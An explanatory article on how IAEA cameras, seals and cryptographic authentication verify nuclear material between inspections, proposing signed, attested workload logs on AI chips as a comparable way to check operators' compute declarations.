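# Authenticated unattended monitoring in IAEA safeguards as a model for data-center logging

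## What is authenticated unattended monitoring, and what is an attested workload log?

Authenticated unattended monitoring is a way of checking what happens inside a facility while no inspector is there. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that nuclear material is used peacefully, leaves cameras, electronic seals and radiation sensors in nuclear plants that others own and run. The instruments record for weeks or months. Cryptography and housings that reveal tampering give the IAEA grounds to trust the recordings. An attested workload log would apply the same idea to computing. AI chips in a data center would produce signed records of what software they ran, when and for how long, and an outside body could compare those records with the operator's own account.

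Authenticated unattended monitoring is a routine, decades-old practice in nuclear safeguards, while the attested workload log is a proposal, and no international body yet exists that could read one. Writers on AI agreements often cite the IAEA as a precedent. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever (2023) argued in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that the most capable AI projects would eventually need something like an IAEA, with powers to inspect and require audits. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) examined the nuclear record for lessons about AI development that depends on thousands of specialised chips.

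### Declaring and verifying

Safeguards are the IAEA's measures for verifying that a State uses nuclear material only as it has declared. They start with information from the State, which reports what nuclear material it holds, gives notice of transfers and describes the design of its facilities. According to the IAEA's introductory brochure on safeguards (IAEA, 2020), the State supplies the great majority of the information the IAEA uses. The rest comes from the IAEA's own checks and from outside sources such as satellite images and scientific literature.

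In June 2025, 191 States had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Most are non-nuclear-weapon States that accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five States that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon States choose which facilities to offer for safeguards, and the IAEA selects from those.

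Inspectors then check the declaration against the material, using methods described in the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011). Counting fuel assemblies or drums shows whether a whole item is missing. Weighing an item, or measuring its neutron and gamma-ray emissions to within a few per cent, can show that part of its contents is missing. Small losses from a plant over a long period are harder to detect, so inspectors send samples to laboratories that can typically measure to better than one per cent.

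All of this tests whether the State's declaration is correct. Instruments installed in a declared plant do little to show whether the declaration is also complete, meaning that the State has no undeclared nuclear material or plants. To check completeness, the IAEA relies on satellite imagery, on environmental sampling, which detects minute traces of nuclear material, and on the wider access that inspectors have in States with an additional protocol (a supplementary agreement that 144 States had in force in mid-2025).

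How much material matters, and how quickly, comes down to two standards. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which, in the brochure's definition, one cannot exclude the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device. The IAEA had 212,814 significant quantities under safeguards in 2018. The timeliness goal is the longest time that the IAEA aims to let pass between the diversion of a significant quantity and its detection. It roughly follows the time a State would need to turn the material into part of a weapon. The standard values for the main materials are these:

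| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium, unirradiated | 8 kg of plutonium | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more, unirradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Uranium below 20%, including natural and depleted | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Spent fuel gets the longer interval because it is intensely radioactive and a State would first have to separate the plutonium chemically. Low-enriched uranium gets a year because it needs further enrichment before anyone could build a weapon from it. The IAEA still invokes these goals in disputes. The IAEA (2026) reports that it reminded Iran of the timeliness goal at the end of July 2025, while pressing for a special report on the country's enriched uranium and for new design information on facilities affected by military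 attacks.

### Continuity of knowledge

Monthly goals would be prohibitively expensive to meet if inspectors had to remeasure everything every month. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of a little over two per location, though the more sensitive ones get many more. The IAEA therefore needs another way to cover the time between visits.

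Between inspections, inspectors rely on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that verified items have not moved or changed since the last check. Suppose an inspector measures the spent fuel going into a storage cask, seals the lid and leaves a camera watching the hall. If she returns to find the seal intact and the images showing no gaps or unexplained movement, she can still use the old measurement. If the seal is broken or a week of images is missing, she knows only what the cask held on the day of the last good record, and somebody has to measure the fuel again, which can be very difficult once the cask is closed.

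The seal and the camera in this example preserve the value of an earlier measurement but don't measure the fuel themselves. The handbook therefore treats them as a backup to accountancy that lets inspectors measure less often. The IAEA has had to rely more on this backup in Ukraine. It reports that where the war impeded inspectors' physical access, surveillance, unattended instruments and remote data collection played a "vital role" in maintaining continuity of knowledge on nuclear material and essential equipment.

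### Unattended and remote monitoring

Unattended monitoring is measurement or surveillance by installed equipment while no inspector is present. Remote monitoring is unattended monitoring in which the equipment also sends its data off site to the inspectorate. Many unattended systems instead store their data locally until an inspector collects it. The inspector must then visit at least as often as the timeliness goal requires, which matters when that goal is short.

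The IAEA says it sends data out of the facility so that inspectors no longer have to collect it by hand and headquarters learns early when an instrument begins to deteriorate. The centralised dry store for spent fuel on the Chornobyl site transmits its data remotely, and between mid-2024 and mid-2025 the IAEA approved routine remote transmission at the light-water reactors in the United Arab Emirates.

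Operators also have reason to favor unattended monitoring. Tolk, Merkle and Aparo (2008), in *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator*, point out that every inspector needs an escort, that escorts have to leave their normal work, and that visits become more disruptive as plants grow larger and more automated. They say the main drawback is the cost of making the equipment trustworthy and checking that it stays so. Tolk and Merkle worked at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, and Aparo at the IAEA, whose safeguards department he now heads.

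The newest equipment counts, for 2025, come from a video that the IAEA showed at its safeguards symposium in November 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The rows for earlier years below come from the IAEA's handbook and its one-page yearly summaries.

| Source and year covered | Surveillance cameras | Seals verified in the year | Facilities monitored remotely |
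| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAEA, 2009 | 1,133 | 28,194 | – |
| IAEA, 2018 | 1,563 | 24,800 | 137 |
| IAEA, 2019 | 1,425 | 25,900 | 140 |
| IAEA, 2020 | 1,530 | 23,600 | 142 |
| IAEA, 2021 | 1,378 | 27,900 | 148 |
| IAEA, 2022 | 1,414 | 25,600 | 159 |
| IAEA, 2023 | 1,376 | 26,000 | 165 |
| Xinhua, 2025 | nearly 1,400 | more than 24,000 | – |

The number of remotely connected facilities rose by a fifth between 2018 and 2023, while the number of cameras fell. The seal column measures work done, not the number of seals in place, although the IAEA's brochure describes the 2018 figure as seals "installed". The 2009 figure is the sum of 19,662 seals that inspectors detached and verified and 8,532 that they verified on the spot.

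The number of unattended systems is harder to establish. The best guide to the scale is probably an older IAEA page, which lists 400 radiation and other sensors alongside more than 1,400 cameras. Reliability is better documented. The IAEA puts the availability of its digital surveillance, measurement systems and electronic seals above 99.9% for the year to June 2025, where availability is one minus the ratio of system failures to system uses. This figure measures breakdowns, so a high value is not evidence that nobody interfered with a working device.

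### Authenticating the data and authenticating the device

The word "authentication" has two meanings, and Tolk and colleagues warn that people confuse them. Data authentication is cryptographic proof that a record came from a particular device in a particular time window and that nobody altered it afterwards. Equipment authentication is a check that the device itself is unaltered and still measures what it should.

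Data can carry a valid signature and still misrepresent what is happening in a facility. If an operator puts a photograph of a quiet storage hall in front of a camera, the camera will produce validly signed pictures of the photograph. Similarly, if somebody reroutes a radiation sensor's cable to a signal generator, the false readings will be validly signed, provided the signing happens further down the line. Tolk and colleagues therefore want sensors, raw-data cables and stored keys inside a tamper-indicating enclosure, a housing that shows evidence if someone has opened or penetrated it, and want the data authenticated before it leaves that enclosure. After that, the data's route matters much less. In at least one installation, the authenticated data travels over the host State's network and is stored on the host State's computers.

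The cryptography that makes this possible rests on a few standard tools.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single pixel of an image produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. But the function is public and involves no secret, so a forger who alters an image can compute a new hash for it. The inspectorate can therefore use a hash to detect alterations only if it has the original hash from a source it trusts.

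A message authentication code adds a secret key that the camera and the inspectorate share. The camera combines the image with the key to compute a short tag, and the inspectorate repeats the computation and compares the results. Someone without the key cannot produce a matching tag, but anyone who can check a tag can also make one, because both steps use the same key.

Public-key cryptography removes that weakness by using a linked pair of keys. The private key stays inside the device, and the public key can be shared with anyone because deriving the private key from it would take an impractical amount of computation.

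To sign a record digitally, the device hashes it and computes a signature from the hash and its private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the signature matches that record and that device, but cannot use that key to create new signatures.

The choice between an authentication code and a signature matters when two parties who distrust each other rely on the same record. If the IAEA and a host State share a secret key, either can accuse the other of fabricating an image, and the cryptography cannot settle the dispute. With a signature, the host State can verify images but cannot forge them, and the same is true of the IAEA if the private key never leaves the camera. The handbook lists non-repudiation, meaning that the originator of a record cannot later disown it, as a data-security requirement separate from authentication. Confidentiality is also separate, because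 anyone who intercepts a signed image can view it unless the device also encrypts it.

Nor does a signature on one image prove that no other images have gone missing. For that, each record needs a time and a place in a sequence. A common method is to make every entry depend on the one before. If *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on are the records and *H* is the hash function, the device computes

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

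and signs each *h*ᵢ. Removing or changing record 50 alters *h*₅₀ and everything after it, so the later signatures no longer fit. The chain has a gap of its own, since someone could cut off the last hundred records and leave a shorter chain that is perfectly consistent. The inspectorate guards against this by receiving the latest value at regular intervals, or by expecting a record at fixed times and treating silence as an anomaly.

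### Attestation and the attested workload log

A camera does one thing for years, but a computer can run different software every hour, so its signature is of little use unless the reader knows what software was running when it signed. Attestation provides this information in a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the hardware and the software it is running.

In a typical scheme, the manufacturer places a private key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. When the machine starts, protected circuitry hashes the firmware and other critical software before letting it run. Engineers call this hash a measurement. The inspectorate sends a new random number, and the chip signs it together with the measurement. The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old, valid response. The inspectorate then checks the signature, follows the certificate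 back to the manufacturer, and looks for the measurement on a list of approved software.

Attestation does electronically some of what an inspector does when she authenticates equipment, but it covers only identity and software. It works only if the private key stays in the chip and the manufacturer issued its certificates honestly. A measurement also identifies only software that somebody has already examined. From the hash of an unfamiliar program, an inspector can tell that the program is unfamiliar but not what it does.

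An attested workload log is a signed, time-ordered record of what ran on AI hardware, tied by attestation to the devices that produced it. An entry might hold:

- the identity of each chip that took part in the job
- the software measurement for those chips
- the start and end of the job
- the amount of computation used, as chip-hours or as an estimated number of arithmetic operations
- the hash of the previous entry, so that deletions show

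The log can record all of these fields without containing the model, the training data or a customer's queries. Such a thin record can be used to estimate how much computation a job performed, though whether it would be enough to tell one kind of work from another is a much harder question. For example, a job that occupies 10,000 chips for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the job performs about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the 10²⁵ threshold at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

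The inspectorate would compare that figure with the operator's declaration, as it does with a weight or a neutron count. If the operator had declared a month of small, unrelated jobs on those chips, it would have to explain the discrepancy. But the log would have no entry for the same job if the operator ran it on 10,000 chips that the inspectorate didn't know about.

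## How do IAEA cameras and seals reveal tampering?

The IAEA's cameras and seals are installed in buildings it doesn't control, where a worker could unscrew a camera housing or cut a seal wire while no inspector is present. The IAEA therefore wants any tampering to leave evidence that the culprit can't remove. In the simplest devices, this evidence is physical, such as a pattern of scratches that no longer matches a photograph. Newer cameras and seals also hold cryptographic keys, which they destroy if somebody breaks into the housing.

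### From film to the DCM-14

By 1978 the IAEA's main surveillance system was a pair of Minolta home-movie cameras with a timer. Richter recalls in *Containment and Surveillance*, a survey from around 2008, that inspectors sometimes had to develop the film in their hotel bathtubs. Videotape gradually replaced film, and between 1999 and 2002 the IAEA approved a family of digital cameras built around a module called the DCM-14.

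The DCM-14 is an electronic unit that works with an ordinary video camera. It digitises and compresses each picture, authenticates and encrypts it, stores it on a memory card and checks whether the scene has changed. The camera and the DCM-14 share a housing that an inspector can seal. A switch detects whether the housing is open, and the system attaches the switch's status and the temperature inside to each image file. Opening the sealed housing therefore breaks the seal, and if the camera is still running, the system records the opening in its image files.

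The module authenticates each picture inside the housing, so the cables and recording computers beyond it can be ordinary commercial products, and Richter notes that outside contractors can repair them. Cutting the cable doesn't destroy the pictures, because a copy stays on the card in the camera.

If the mains power fails, the camera and module can run on battery for ten days at one picture every ten minutes, or for one day at one picture a minute. Both come to 1,440 pictures, so battery life seems to depend almost entirely on how many pictures the camera takes. This is one reason the IAEA takes still pictures instead of filming continuously. A portable version with larger batteries can run for up to 100 days without outside power.

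The IAEA looked repeatedly for a commercial camera that could do all this and found none that was immediately suitable. But custom equipment becomes outdated. Richter estimates that a new safeguards camera takes at least four to five years to design, test and approve, and the IAEA expects to use it for up to ten years after that. By 2008, most of the technology in the DCM-14 was 10 to 15 years old.

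### The Next Generation Surveillance System

The IAEA began work on a replacement in 2005, with help from Germany and the United States. The Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS) consists of a new camera (the DCM-C5) and a rack of storage, power and control units.

The camera has a sealed core at its centre. Fournier's *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (2016) says the core protects the optical sensor, the critical electronics and the cryptographic secrets, and actively monitors itself for tampering. Sandia National Laboratories' training slides on the system, *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012), describe a housing that destroys the camera's keys when somebody tampers with it.

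The housing combines two kinds of physical protection described in *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015). Optical fibres run through its walls, and a drill that cuts a fibre interrupts the light in it. The outside is anodised aluminium, which has a thin oxide layer with a different texture from the metal beneath. A scratch or hole exposes the bare metal, which an inspector can see.

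Fournier also mentions three layers of cryptographic protection, which appear to match three described in the Sandia slides. The camera signs each picture, encrypts the signed picture for storage, and sends it over an authenticated and encrypted connection. A master key encrypts the private keys that the camera stores.

The IAEA handbook says that third parties can install and exchange parts outside the core without compromising the authenticity of the data, because all the sensitive parts and data are in the core. With the DCM-14, only the IAEA could touch the camera housing and anything inside it, whereas in the NGSS that restriction applies only to the core. If a storage drive in the rack fails, a local technician can replace it without waiting for IAEA staff.

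A careless or dishonest repair could still lose data, so the system keeps several copies. It saves each picture to a card in the camera, then to a second card in an interface unit that serves only that camera, and then to a pair of mirrored drives. The units in the rack have their own backup power, and the camera has a local battery.

The camera can take up to one picture a second and record four separate fields of view at once. With a fisheye lens it covers more than 180 degrees, so one new camera can sometimes replace several old ones. That may help explain why the IAEA's camera count has fallen since 2018.

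The camera takes pictures at fixed intervals and can also respond to signals from other sensors. For example, a data line connects it to electronic seals, and opening a seal triggers a picture. The inspector then has both the time the seal opened and an image of what was happening.

Installation has taken much longer than the IAEA first hoped. In 2011 the IAEA planned to begin replacing its DCM-14 systems in 2012 and to finish by 2020. *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* (Hadfi, 2014) reports that more than 1,200 cameras still had to be replaced and estimates that this would take four to five years. A later conference paper, *Designing A Dynamic, Versatile Safeguards Surveillance Fleet With Modern Technology Advancements*, describes the rollout as "approaching completion". Because the two generations have coexisted for so long, the new review program described in *Next Generation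 Surveillance Review (NGSR)* was designed to play recordings from both.

The IAEA publishes its total number of cameras but apparently not how many are NGSS units, and it doesn't seem to have announced a named successor to the NGSS. *Designing A Dynamic, Versatile Safeguards Surveillance Fleet With Modern Technology Advancements* reports that thinking about a future generation began before the current one was fully in place, because commercial surveillance technology was advancing so quickly. As with the DCM-14, a camera that takes years to design and approve, and years more to install, is partly out of date by the time the last unit is in place.

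### How often a camera takes a picture

A single picture can show that a cask is out of place, but not whether it was entering or leaving the store. The IAEA therefore sets the interval between pictures so that the camera takes at least two of any removal, which is enough to show the direction of movement.

Suppose the fastest possible removal takes *T* minutes and the camera takes a picture every *d* minutes. No matter when the removal starts, the camera will photograph it at least *T*/*d* times, rounded down to a whole number. For at least two pictures to be guaranteed, *d* must be at most half of *T*.

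Suppose nobody could remove a cask from a spent-fuel store in less than 20 minutes. For any removal to appear in at least two pictures, the camera must take one at least every 10 minutes. With a 12-minute interval, it might take pictures at 12:00, 12:12 and 12:24, and somebody who worked from 12:01 to 12:21 would appear only once. With a 10-minute interval, the same person would appear at 12:10 and 12:20. At six pictures an hour, the camera would take 12,960 in 90 days.

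A ten-minute interval is the upper limit in this example and allows no margin, because losing one picture could leave the inspector with only one view of the removal. The IAEA handbook calls for an interval "significantly shorter" than the fastest removal time. At five minutes, the camera would photograph the removal at least four times and take 25,920 pictures in 90 days.

The calculation depends on the accuracy of the 20-minute estimate, which varies with the building, the cranes and the weight of the load. In practice, intervals range from one second to ten minutes or more. Hadfi, who led the IAEA's surveillance team, told Fournier that longer intervals are enough in a store where moving anything takes a crane, while cameras in enrichment plants record more often. If the operator installs a faster crane, somebody has to recalculate the interval.

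Short intervals quickly fill a camera's storage. One picture a second for 90 days is about 7.8 million pictures. A 2-gigabyte card in a DCM-14 camera holds up to 150,000, enough for nearly three years at ten-minute intervals but for less than two days at one-second intervals. A camera can instead record only when the scene changes or another sensor gives a signal. Richter reports that this can reduce the number of pictures by a factor of up to 20, which could cut 90 days of pictures at ten-minute intervals from about 13,000 to about 650.

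Shortening the interval between pictures does not help if the object is too small in the picture to recognise, or if the room is dark. The IAEA warns that a loss of light eventually makes surveillance inconclusive, and it developed a battery-powered lamp to back up the plant's own lighting.

### Passive seals

A seal closes a loop of wire or fibre through a lid, door or valve, so that nobody can open it without breaking the loop or the seal. Each seal has a unique identity, because otherwise an intruder could cut it off and attach another. The IAEA's general-purpose seals differ mainly in where an inspector can check them and whether they record when they were opened.

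| Seal | Main evidence of tampering | Where inspectors check it | Records when it was opened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metal cap seal | Damage, or marks that do not match | IAEA headquarters | No |
| COBRA fibre seal | A changed pattern of light | On site | No |
| Field-verifiable passive seal | Damage, or etched patterns that do not match | On site | No |
| Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS) | A logged opening, or erased keys | On site or remotely | Yes |

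By 1966 the IAEA had adopted a seal used by the United States Internal Revenue Service, and the metal cap seal descends from it. An inspector threads a wire through the item, ties a knot inside the seal body and snaps a copper cap over it. Separating the cap from the base leaves visible damage, and with the knot inside, the loop can be opened only by cutting it.

Before issuing a seal, the IAEA photographs the random scratches and smears of solder on its inner surfaces. At the end of the sealing period the inspector cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters, where staff compare the marks with the photograph. A forger would have to reproduce marks that he cannot see without opening the seal.

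The cap seal is small, cheap and quick to attach, which matters where the inspector is exposed to radiation. Its main drawback is that the IAEA learns the result only after the seal has travelled to Vienna. The wire is another weak point, since somebody might cut it and splice it back together. In 2011 the IAEA was preparing an instrument to find such splices by inducing electric currents in the wire.

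The COBRA seal has a bundle of plastic optical fibres instead of a wire. Closing the seal randomly cuts some of the fibres, so light shone through the loop produces a pattern that no other seal has. The inspector photographs the pattern at installation and compares it with a new photograph at each visit, without removing the seal. The later COBRA V has reflective metal particles in its plastic body that form a second random pattern.

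The newest of the three is the field-verifiable passive seal, which the IAEA demonstrated at a General Conference side event before a wider rollout planned for 2023. It is no larger than a coin, is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, and needs no tools or batteries. Its parts are etched with patterns that a handheld reader checks on the spot. The reader also records who attached the seal, where and when, details that inspectors previously tracked by hand. The IAEA intends the new seal to eventually replace all the copper and brass cap seals.

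These seals cannot show when someone opened them. If an inspector finds a cut wire three months after the last check, someone could have cut it on any day in between.

### The electronic seal

The EOSS, an electronic seal the IAEA approved in 2005, records the time. It is a small box with a loop of optical fibre that plugs into it at both ends.

A laser in the box sends a short pulse of light into the fibre about every 125 milliseconds, and a sensor at the other end detects the pulse if the loop is closed. If the pulse doesn't arrive, the seal records an opening with the date and time, and it records the closing when the light returns. The sensor also checks for light while the laser is off, because such light would suggest that somebody was feeding a false signal into the fibre.

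To defeat the loop, an intruder would have to cut the fibre and restore the path of the light in the eighth of a second between two pulses. The fibre carries light in a single beam 9 micrometres across, so the cut ends would have to line up very precisely. The IAEA wrote in 2011 that it knew of no way to defeat the loop like this. The loop can be more than a kilometre long, so one seal can protect several doors or containers.

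The seal keeps a separate log of openings and closings. A second log records when users connect to the seal and generate new keys, along with suspicious events such as refused commands from the network. A third log contains state-of-health data, such as battery use and the highest and lowest temperatures.

An intruder might attack the box instead of the fibre, to edit the logs or copy the keys. The box therefore has two compartments. The outer one contains the main batteries and the connectors, which need regular service, and the inner one contains everything that matters for security. Microswitches detect any opening of the electronic housing. A foil of very fine wires covers the housing's inner walls, so drilling through them would break a wire.

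If the switches or the foil detect an intrusion, the seal deletes its keys. A separate emergency battery, which lasts about ten years, powers the deletion, so an intruder cannot prevent it by first disconnecting the main supply. Richter also describes a precaution against freezing. Some memory chips hold their contents for a long time without power at very low temperatures, so an attacker could in theory chill the seal, short-circuit the battery and read the keys. The seal therefore monitors its temperature and erases the keys before it gets that cold.

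Erasing a seal's keys prevents an intruder who has opened it from producing messages that the IAEA would accept as coming from that seal. This matters particularly for the EOSS, which according to Richter authenticates its data with Triple DES, a cipher that uses a shared secret key. Anyone who extracted that key could forge the seal's messages. After erasure, the seal can no longer authenticate its data, and the inspector treats it as compromised.

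The disadvantage is that an innocent fault can look much like tampering. If a seal erased its keys because a storage room was exceptionally cold, the IAEA would lose continuity of knowledge, just as it would after an attack, and someone might have to measure the material again.

Because an electronic seal logs each opening and closing, the IAEA can also let plant staff attach or detach it, then compare the log with the activities that the operator declared. Electronic seals were still a small minority in 2006. According to Richter, the IAEA was then using some 30,000 passive seals a year and about 2,000 active (electronic) ones.

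The seals age, as the cameras do. The IAEA replaced the EOSS's predecessor partly because the manufacturer no longer supported it. *Lifecycle Study of the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS)*, from a joint American and German project by Smartt, Brotz and colleagues, examined how the EOSS would hold up through reactor operation, fuel removal and decommissioning, and which upgrades might keep it usable for another decade.

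### The container matters as much as the seal

IAEA seals reveal tampering but, as the agency itself says, provide no physical protection. Anyone with pliers can cut the wire of a cap seal. With a passive seal, the IAEA finds out at the next inspection, while a remotely connected EOSS can show the opening much earlier. A lock would probably be no more useful, because operators need to reach their own equipment in an emergency, and if someone picked the lock without leaving a trace, the inspector would have no sign of it.

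An intruder can also bypass the seal by drilling through the side of the container, or by cutting out a panel and welding it back. Smartt and Gastelum note that a device on the lid cannot detect this, and Richter argues that even a perfect seal would not maintain continuity of knowledge unless the inspector also knew that the container was intact.

The inspector has to examine the seal's loop, the points where it attaches, and the whole surface of the container, including the welds. This is fairly manageable for the IAEA's own instrument cabinets, because the IAEA can choose the design and gives them a powder-coat finish that makes repairs easier to spot. Storage casks and shipping containers are harder, because they come in many types and are specified by operators, who may not allow the IAEA to paint or modify them.

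Inspectors have checked most containers by eye, but some instruments can help. A laser scanner can map the tiny pits and dents around a closure weld, and a second scan months later will show whether somebody has cut and rewelded it. Another instrument induces currents in a metal wall to detect where drilling or plugging has changed the metal. But containers in an industrial plant also get scratched in normal use, and the back or underside of a heavy cask may be out of reach. As an extra check, the IAEA periodically remeasures a small random sample of the material under seal or camera.

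### Two devices on the same path

Where nuclear material is hard to reach, and so hard to remeasure, the IAEA often covers each credible diversion path with two devices. A diversion path is a way somebody might remove material, such as through the lid of a cask or the gate of a storage pond. The two devices must work independently, and no single fault or trick should defeat both. The IAEA's examples are two different types of seal, a seal and a camera, or two surveillance systems that use different techniques.

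Suppose, for illustration, that each of two devices has a 1 in 100 chance of failing between inspections. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same period is 1 in 10,000. If the devices share a power supply that has a 1 in 200 chance of failing, the chance of losing both is at least 1 in 200, which is 50 times as high, even though the devices themselves are no less reliable.

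A second cap seal on the same lid would add little protection against deliberate tampering, because someone who could open one without a trace could open the other. The IAEA typically pairs COBRA seals with cap seals, so an intruder would have to counterfeit both a pattern of cut fibres and a set of scratches. The second seal also protects honest operators, because the IAEA can still rely on its earlier measurement if a forklift breaks one seal but leaves the other intact.

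Connecting two devices can make them less independent. A camera that took pictures only when an electronic seal opened would take none if somebody defeated the seal. The camera also has to take pictures on its own schedule to count as a second line of defence.

### False scenes in front of the lens

All the camera's protections begin at the lens, so none of them can detect a photograph placed in front of it. Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues call this "before the lens" tampering in *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*. Time stamps don't help either. If somebody plays last month's images on a screen in front of the camera, it will sign them with today's date.

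The simplest countermeasure is to install several cameras and place each one in view of another. Anyone who holds a photograph in front of one camera then appears in another camera's pictures. Adding a different kind of sensor also helps. The IAEA often reviews pictures together with radiation readings, so an operator who faked a still scene while moving spent fuel past a neutron detector would have to fake the detector's readings too.

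The IAEA has also worked on a laser range finder for its cameras, which would presumably detect a flat picture placed a few centimetres from the camera to imitate a wall 20 metres away. Richter's equipment list, which follows the 2003 edition of the IAEA handbook, lists the device as "under development", as does the handbook's 2011 edition.

Another approach is to change the scene in a way that the forger can't predict. Baldwin and colleagues propose shining small spots of light into the room and varying their colour, position and timing at random under the inspectorate's control. Software would then check the pictures for the expected spots, which would be missing from a photograph or an old recording. A clock on the wall would not work because the operator can set it to any time.

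They developed the idea for highly radioactive rooms, where only a set of mirrors sits inside and the camera stays behind a shielding wall. The image travels a long way to the sensor, and somebody could substitute another image on the way. Baldwin, Sweatt and Thomas point out in a companion paper, *Standoff Video Surveillance for High Radiation Applications*, that a light signal added at the mirrors would show only that this path was intact. The arrangement would then be as trustworthy as an ordinary camera, which somebody can still fool with a photograph. A light signal projected onto the scene and recorded in the picture also tests whether the scene is real.

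In a 2014 test, the Sandia team fitted a DCM-C5 with a two-metre optical path and LEDs of four colours, two of them infrared, and pointed it at a toolbox. A blue spot was visible on the toolbox even in a brightly lit room. The team had not yet synchronised the lights with the camera or automated the search for the spots.

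## How does a sensor record reach Vienna and get reviewed?

A camera's picture may travel over the plant's cables, the host State's network and the public internet before an inspector sees it. The IAEA can't guard this whole route, so it relies on protection that the camera adds before the picture leaves the housing.

Suppose a camera photographs a spent-fuel store at ten past two in the morning. If the plant has remote monitoring, the picture typically goes through these steps:

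1. The camera adds a time or a running number to the picture and signs both together.
2. The camera encrypts the signed picture and saves a copy.
3. A collection computer at the plant gathers the picture along with data from other instruments.
4. An encrypted link carries the data to the IAEA's data centre in Vienna.
5. Software there checks the signature and looks for gaps.
6. An inspector reviews the pictures and compares them with the operator's declaration.

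### Signing close to the sensor

A camera can sign a picture within centimetres of the chip that captured it, but other instruments are more spread out. A neutron detector, for example, produces electrical pulses, and the electronics that count them may be in another room. The system can't sign the pulses until those electronics have turned them into numbers, so anyone who reaches the cable between the detector and the electronics can feed in false pulses. The IAEA therefore wants such cables to run through tamper-indicating conduit, which is piping that shows whether someone has cut into it.

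Tolk and colleagues describe a safeguards system whose designers overlooked the need for conduit. The plant's builders laid the long cables between the sensors and the digitising electronics without it, and workers later had to fit several hundred metres of it. They also had to add junction boxes with seals, because they could pull only a limited length of cable through the conduit at a time.

The retrofit cost much more than it would have during construction. The conduit and the seals on the junction boxes also need continuing inspection, sometimes from scaffolding. Tolk and colleagues point out that much of the conduit would have been unnecessary if the digitising electronics had been closer to the sensors.

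In the installation mentioned earlier, the host State's network carries the signed data and its computers store them. The State could delete or withhold a record, but it couldn't alter one without invalidating the signature. According to Tolk and colleagues, the computers that store signed data don't even need seals in many cases.

Signing data at the sensor isn't always possible. For example, some cameras view a highly radioactive room through mirrors. Inspectors have more to check when the unsigned part of the path is longer.

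### Counters and clocks

Data authentication also has to tie a picture to a particular time, which a signature on the picture alone can't do. Somebody could record a night of genuine pictures of a quiet hall and resend them the next night while moving a cask, and every signature would still be valid.

To prevent this kind of replay, the camera includes a counter or a time value in the data it signs. Suppose it takes a picture every ten minutes and has reached number 4,001. The picture from the same time yesterday was number 3,857. If someone sends yesterday's picture again, the signature will be valid but the number will be 144 too low, and the software in Vienna can reject it. The sender can't renumber the picture because the signature also covers the number.

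A counter shows the order of the pictures but not when the camera took them. Inspectors also need the time so they can compare the pictures with the operator's declarations, for example that a cask would move on Tuesday at 14:00. The IAEA handbook suggests getting the time from either trustworthy clocks in the storage equipment or a trusted time-stamping service.

Clocks drift, and one that gains two seconds a day is three minutes fast after 90 days, which could make it hard to match a picture to the opening of a seal. A bigger danger is that somebody might deliberately set the clock to the wrong time, so that an undeclared removal seems to have happened during a declared one. The instrument must therefore check that a command to change its clock comes from the IAEA.

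A counter and a clock cannot ensure that a record arrives. If picture number 4,001 never reaches Vienna, the inspector knows that it is missing but not what it showed.

### What encryption hides

For States, encryption is mainly a way to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The IAEA also has a reason to hide some data from the plant operator, even data about the operator's own material.

Suppose a plant fills containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, and the IAEA's instrument currently reads 0.5% too high. An operator who knew this could take 10 g from each container and still declare 2 kg. Each container would hold 1.99 kg, but the instrument would show almost exactly 2 kg. After 800 containers the operator would have 8 kg, which is one significant quantity.

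The operator could learn about the error by comparing the instrument's past readings with his own more accurate measurements. According to the handbook, such readings may need protection until the instrument is recalibrated.

Encryption doesn't hide that a message exists or how long it is. If a camera sent more data whenever it detected movement, someone watching the encrypted traffic could learn what does and doesn't trigger it. The handbook's remedy is padding, adding meaningless data so that the traffic reveals less.

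### Storage, collection and transmission

Someone could destroy all the copies that a camera system keeps at the plant before an inspector arrives. Regular transmission to Vienna reduces the risk of losing the records, because the copies already there would survive.

The collection computer saves inspectors from visiting every instrument in a large plant. Instruments increasingly send their data to it over a network, sometimes wirelessly, which avoids expensive cabling. If every instrument signs its own data, someone who takes over the computer can delete records but can't forge them. If the computer receives unsigned data, it has to be sealed like the sensors and cables, because anyone who controlled it could change the readings before they were signed.

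The data usually leave the plant through a virtual private network (VPN). A VPN device encrypts the data and a matching device at the other end decrypts them, so two distant networks can exchange data over the public internet almost as if a private cable connected them. The IAEA uses a commercial device with a built-in firewall, which blocks unwanted connections. Independent assessors found that, at the several sites they examined, the devices appeared to be properly configured and critical systems appeared to be isolated from the internet.

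The VPN prevents outsiders from reading the data, changing them on the way or connecting to the instruments. But it doesn't stop false readings from being sent to Vienna, and it stops working if somebody cuts the line. If the operator agrees, the IAEA can also use the connection to maintain equipment and install software updates remotely.

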